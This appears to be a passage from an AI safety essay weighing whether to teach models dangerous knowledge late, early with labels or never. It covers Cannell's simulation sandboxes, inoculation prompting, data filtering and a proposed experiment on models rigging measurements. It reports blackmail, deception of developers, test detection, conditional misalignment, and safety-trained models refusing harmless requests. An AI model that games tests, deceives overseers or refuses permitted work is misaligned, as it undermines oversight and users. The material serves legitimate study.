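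The blackmail research gives some reason to worry about smaller changes in context. The model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, even though the name gave it no new skill and no argument for misconduct. A model's beliefs about the character it is playing can evidently have a large effect on its behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a related concern from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who thinks the problem could become far worse once models start to see themselves as superhuman AIs, because the stories about such AIs are much darker.

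A commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained* expected a smart enough model to work out reasons for misconduct even if a filter removed stories about misbehaving AI, much as the argument for postponement predicts. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) similarly argues that present models can combine and extend entirely safe pretraining text into unsafe behaviour. It proposes inserting regular reflections on safety into the pretraining text, so that the model learns both how to assess what it reads and what to expect from an AI.

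## Whether to teach dangerous knowledge late, early or never

Developers have to decide when, if ever, a model should learn a dangerous subject. They can wait until its values seem good, teach the subject from the start with labels or commentary that mark it as wrong, or never teach it.

Teaching a model dangerous knowledge late makes sense only if the values it formed without that knowledge will last after it learns it. Teaching the knowledge early makes sense only if a model can learn about bad conduct without adopting it. Never teaching it doesn't require trusting the model's values, but the knowledge then has to be kept out for as long as anyone uses the model.

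### Raising an AI in a world without computers

The most ambitious plan for teaching late comes from Jacob Cannell, in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). He proposed raising AIs inside simulated worlds, like video games, that contain no modern technology. The AIs would have no word for "computer" or "simulation", so they would be very unlikely to suspect a test. Developers would watch how the AIs treated one another and keep the designs that produced altruists. They would wait until then to train an AI of that design in our world and teach it what we know.

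Cannell expected human-level AI to work much like a brain and to learn values by growing up among others. Each agent would start with a selfish drive for empowerment, roughly the ability to influence its own future. Mathematically, empowerment is how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens next. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A prisoner who can reach only one room has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, while someone who can choose between eight rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

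To gain influence, the agent has to predict other agents, which includes learning what they want. Its designers would connect those predictions to its own motivation, so that by adulthood it would maximise something like

U = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …,

where each V is its estimate of how well another agent's wishes are being met and each w is a weight. The hard part is finding the V's among billions of learned connections. Cannell thinks evolution solved a similar problem with crude built-in signals. Babies have a simple face detector, little more than a detector of smileys, which helps the brain locate the far better face recognition it learns later.

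In the hardest test, one agent would gain enough magic to rule its world. Cannell wanted magic in place of technology so that developers could see how agents use powerful inventions without the agents learning about real ones. This agent could either die to bring all the others back to life and give them lasting power, or rule forever at everyone else's expense. Human judges would score its conduct, partly by reading its thoughts. Developers could also copy the other agents, living and dead, out of several finished worlds and ask which world they would choose to live in.

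Cannell worried more about religion than about escape, because an agent that expected a god to judge it after death would have a selfish reason to behave well. Its good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence of good values. Today's models cause the same problem when they suspect they are being tested. He suggested designing worlds without divine judgement, or with gods who judged people on something unrelated to kindness. The Aztecs, for example, believed in a paradise for people killed by lightning or drowning.

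### An ignorant agent's test and an informed agent's conduct

The main objection is that the tests measure ignorant agents, while the released AI would be informed. One critic, who strongly supported testing in sandboxes, feared that the same code would produce a well-behaved AI in a simulation and a dangerous one in the real world. The released AI would also normally be a new agent, because Cannell wanted to test designs more than individual agents, so its developers would be relying on the good behaviour of earlier agents with the same design.

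Steven Byrnes described one way this could go wrong in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022). An AI that tries to empower people pursues an approximation of what they want, and approximations tend to fail in new environments. Byrnes imagined an AI that sets up a system of contracts that works better than trust and friendship, then removes people's desire for either. This might make people more powerful, but he would still call it a terrible outcome. In a medieval village, nobody can edit minds and friends are a source of power, so the same AI would protect friendship and pass the test.

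Cannell answered that the AI should also learn what people want in the short term and should be cautious about changing them. On the wider objection, he agreed that a simulation can't make a bad design safe, just as a collection of labelled photographs can't make a program recognise objects. He wanted tests across a huge range of worlds. He thought altruism was general enough that the details of physics would matter much less than they do in simulating a nuclear explosion. The agents would also meet others with very different values, so they would have to learn to serve whatever values they found, and could later learn ours. He compared the risk with that of bringing new people into the world, which isn't zero either.

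The variety of values is the most convincing part of this reply. An agent that has served a hundred different peoples well probably doesn't depend on one particular set of values. But it may still behave well only because all hundred worlds lacked something. Cannell's simulations would keep minds separate from matter, so no agent could discover that its own mind runs on a machine it could copy or alter. On release it would learn this, and also that people had been testing it. One commenter worried that it might want revenge when it found out how many earlier AIs they had shut down.

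Developers could reduce the gap by adding knowledge in stages and checking whether altruism declined as the worlds became more advanced. Cannell expected to begin with low-technology worlds. Steady altruism across ten stages would be much better evidence than a perfect score at the first, though the last step would still take agents into a world that none had seen.

Peter McCluskey's *Blog post review* (2022) found the plan reasonably promising. McCluskey was fairly confident that researchers could keep an AI from breaking out if that were their top priority, and more worried about what they would have to leave out of the simulation. A small village is probably enough to expose many kinds of psychopath, but it doesn't show how an AI treats outsiders. A world with few resources might also make the AI less ambitious than it would be in ours.

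McCluskey proposed testing whether the AI would handle mind uploading well. To pass, it would have to help someone who wanted to copy their mind into a computer, but not pressure them before they were satisfied that the copy was faithful. Cannell agreed that this mattered and admitted that it may be difficult to imitate in a world without computers. Some of the decisions that people most need to test involve the technology that the plan withholds.

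The two also disagreed about how much computing the plan would need. Cannell argued that if developers need N training runs to find a good design, simulations raise the total to only N + 1, or 2% more when N is 50, because only the final run has to use real-world knowledge. That estimate assumes that agents can learn as well in an invented world as from the internet, which already exists and is full of human knowledge. McCluskey expected the plan to fail by default, either because it needed too much computing to be competitive or because developers released AIs without enough testing.

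Companies have since built their leading models from internet text, so Cannell's plan would now mean starting again with a different kind of AI. He had warned that a capable model trained on the internet would be very hard to contain and therefore hard to test. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects a related plan to make an AI doubt that the real world is real. It points out that in many circumstances AIs can already tell when someone is testing them.

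### Teaching it early, with a label

Developers can mark bad material in the training text instead of hiding it from the model. One way is to insert control tokens, special markers that label what follows as good or bad. The model learns to write both kinds of text, and the finished system always starts from the "good" marker. Siddiqui and colleagues describe adding to or annotating unwanted data as a common strategy, with claims that it often works better than filtering alone.

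To see why this could work, suppose 5% of the sentences in a training set are abusive, and a classifier marks 95% of those as bad, along with 1% of the harmless ones. About 0.27% of the sentences marked "good" would then be abusive. A model that faithfully imitated the "good" sentences would be abusive about a nineteenth as often as one that imitated the whole set, but would still be able to recognise abuse.

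The warning markers in *Safety Pretraining* were a version of this idea, and they worked best when the researchers used them from pretraining onward. Their weakness is that anyone who can enter the markers can choose how the model behaves. A company can stop its users from entering the "bad" marker, but someone who has downloaded the weights can begin a prompt with it and get the text the developers were trying to prevent.

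Inoculation prompting does something similar with an ordinary instruction that asks for the bad behaviour during fine-tuning and is removed afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* demonstrates this with school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normal fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model still answered other questions in English, but often in capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. The model later used Spanish about 60% of the time, but almost never if the Spanish examples had included the instruction.

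The researchers think the instruction works by making the habit less surprising. If a model gives a Spanish opening word a probability of 1%, the training penalty is about 4.6. With the instruction, the probability might be 90% and the penalty about 0.1. The pressure to raise that word's score is proportional to 1 minus its probability, which falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Training therefore changes the model's general behaviour less.

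This explanation suggests a problem for filtering, because an instruction can make something less surprising only if the model knows what the instruction means. The researchers tested this by teaching a small model to write in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. If a filter removed every description of cheating, it might therefore be impossible to inoculate the model against cheating by naming it.

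That is why O'Brien and colleagues first trained their model on about 300 million tokens of documents explaining what their invented "research mode" meant. In one document, someone has jaw pain and a heavy left arm after lifting weights. The AI in research mode recommends rest and ibuprofen, and a note explains that outside the mode it would tell them to get emergency help. After fine-tuning on dangerous advice, the model gave such advice 21% of the time outside the mode, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but was not trained on the documents.

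The documents also helped when they described different kinds of harm, such as AIs deceiving their developers or assisting criminals. So the model seems to have learned something broader than a list of forbidden answers. This is encouraging for early teaching, because developers can't write an explanation for every harmful thing a model might later learn.

However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that prompts resembling the inoculation instruction could bring the bad behaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers and including written reasoning both reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its real models, and that training probably included both.

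Dubiński and colleagues also showed that standard tests can miss such a problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when the prompt also asked it to format its answer as code. Further training on 10,000 examples of good conversation didn't reliably fix models trained on insecure code alone.

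A model that already behaves well can be hard to inoculate with instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that these instructions often failed to produce the bad behaviour they described, perhaps because the model refused. It proposes instead to put the unwanted behaviour in an adapter, a small add-on to the network that developers remove before release.

A big advantage of early teaching over Cannell's plan is that developers can test the informed model itself. But a label only helps with knowledge that is dangerous because of how it might influence the model. A terrorist can ignore a label on a pathogen recipe that warns against making it.

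### Leaving it out for good

The case for permanent exclusion is therefore strongest for technical facts. *On excluding dangerous information from training* makes this case only for models of the near and medium future, and says that exclusion wouldn't directly help with the alignment problem or do much about superintelligence. Exclusion would force a misuser either to train an advanced model or to obtain the weights of an existing one and fine-tune them, which takes skill, money and time. Soldiers, scientists and security testers who need the knowledge could use narrow models trained for the purpose.

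The author also argued that a filter could miss a few documents without much harm, because models needed many examples to learn anything. This argument is less reassuring now that models are stronger. The results on larger models suggested that a very capable one may be able to learn from just the few documents the filter missed.

In medicine, knowing how to treat people often involves knowing how something harms them. Atropine blocks some of the effects of nerve-agent poisoning, and a doctor has to understand those effects to judge the dose. A vaccine developer needs to know which changes might help a virus evade immunity. Filtered models generally do about as well as others on broad tests of knowledge, but such tests are a poor measure of how useful a model is to someone whose work is close to the subject that was filtered out.

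Withholding security knowledge from a model can harm people who never chose to use it. One reader of the post worried that the model would write insecure code, which would give criminals free computing power to attack others. At best the model would warn users that it couldn't write secure code, but the reader expected people in a hurry to ignore the warning. Keeping common bugs in the training data, as the author suggested, would reduce this harm, but it wouldn't help someone whose job is to test whether a system would survive a real attack.

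Withholding dangerous knowledge also makes a model less useful for defensive research. A model that knows nothing about how AIs deceive their overseers can't do much to improve oversight, and one that has never read about engineered viruses can give only limited help in designing a test to detect them. Removable knowledge modules would reduce this loss by letting a company give approved researchers a model with the knowledge included, without a second training run.

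Requiring approval for access and offering narrow models both favour large organisations. A bank or a university hospital can fill in the forms or pay for a special model, while a rural clinic or a volunteer who maintains free software may have to go without. Filtering benefits everyone who might otherwise have been a victim, and that could well outweigh what these smaller users lose. But the company choosing the filter bears only part of the loss and has little reason to measure the rest.

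Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that restrictions on capability cause most of the performance loss that people usually blame on alignment training. They support this conjecture by pointing out that models with safety training sometimes refuse harmless requests. If they are right, a developer who trusts a model's values could recover some usefulness by lifting restrictions.

### When a delay is worth having

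A rough formula for the net benefit of withholding a subject for T years is

T(h − c) + L(q₀ − q_T).

Here h is the harm that the model's ignorance prevents each year, and c is the value of the medical help, security and research lost each year because of that ignorance. L is the loss if the informed model turns out badly, q₀ is the chance of that if the model learns the subject today, and q_T is the chance if it learns the subject after the delay.

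The second part is zero unless someone uses the time. Delay can work well in software, where security researchers who discover a flaw often give the maker 90 days to fix it before they publish, and by then the knowledge is much less dangerous. A recipe for a toxin doesn't become less dangerous in this way. Withholding it for five years helps afterwards only if people use those years to develop better treatments, stronger safeguards or models whose values hold when they know the recipe. If nobody does, the delay can still be worthwhile for the harm it prevents while it lasts, as long as h is greater than c.

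The size of h depends on whether relearning costs more than likely misusers can afford. If a company keeps the model's weights private, misusers have to get the missing material past its monitoring, perhaps many times. If the weights are published, they can fine-tune the model as much as they like. The typical misuser's budget then matters less, because one capable person can restore the knowledge and give the new weights to everyone else. If relearning costs $50,000 and a thousand people each have $500, none of them can afford it alone, but the defence fails as soon as one richer person does it and shares the result.

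Developers also have to **keep the ignorant model's record separate from the informed one's**. If a filtered model behaves well in 10,000 independent sessions, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 sessions of that kind, but they have learned very little about sessions in which it has the missing knowledge. If they skip later tests or add a search tool sooner because of the clean record, q_T could end up higher than q₀, and the delay will have made the problem worse. Cannell's plan is especially vulnerable to this mistake because his simulations are meant to produce a record on which to base the release.

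These conditions favour withholding details about pathogens from a model that a company runs and monitors. They favour hiding the idea of deception from an agent much less, since a good reasoner could rediscover it on its own. If the weights are published, the benefit of withholding depends on how quickly someone is likely to restore and share what the developers removed.

### The disclosure experiment

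Whether to teach a model dangerous knowledge late, early or never depends largely on how a model without that knowledge would behave if it gained it. Researchers could test this by training four models that differ only in what they read about one kind of misconduct. Rigging a measurement would be a good example to use because it is fairly harmless and easy to detect.

| Model | Pretraining text about rigging | Documents supplied after values training |
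|---|---|---|
| Informed | Included, without labels | How to rig the measurement |
| Labelled | Included, with commentary saying why it is wrong | How to rig the measurement |
| Told late | Removed | How to rig the measurement |
| Never told | Removed | Something unrelated, of equal length |

All four would have the same values training. The researchers would then give them tasks in which rigging the measurement was the easiest way to succeed, and count how often each did it.

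If the model that was told late cheated no more often than the one told early, its values would have survived the new knowledge and the delay would have done no harm. If it cheated more, that would probably be because it had never practised resisting this temptation, which would favour teaching early. If it cheated less, that would support something like Cannell's plan, in which a model forms its values before it learns how to get around them. The model that was never told would show what permanent ignorance achieves and whether a model finds the trick by itself.

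Giving every model the same values training is harder than it sounds. A model trained on examples about not rigging measurements also learns that rigging is possible. The researchers would therefore have to use general lessons about honesty. That puts the informed models at a disadvantage, because a real developer would train them on the specific temptation. A second round could give each model the best training its knowledge allowed.

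The researchers should supply the documents in the context for some tests and by fine-tuning for others. Fine-tuning on any subject can weaken a model's values, so the informed models should receive the same documents. The researchers should also vary the wording and format of the tasks, because Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that misconduct may appear only when a prompt resembles the text the model learned it from.

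Detecting small differences would take many sessions. Researchers need about 1,140 sessions with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one cheats 4% of the time and another 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, they need about 23,500 with each. Sessions take little compute, but researchers also need to train each version several times, since two copies trained on the same text can differ by chance.

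*Alignment Pretraining* and *Deep Ignorance* each cover part of this design, but neither gave a filtered model the missing text after training its values. O'Brien and colleagues come closer. They put models with and without an early explanation of AI misconduct through the same harmful fine-tuning, and found that the explanation helped. But the fine-tuning rewarded bad behaviour instead of just describing it, and the models already knew about misconduct, so the comparison can't show what a model without that knowledge would do after gaining it.

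The filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* are public, so researchers could use them for the simpler test of refusals proposed earlier without pretraining any models themselves. These models are probably too weak for realistic work as agents.
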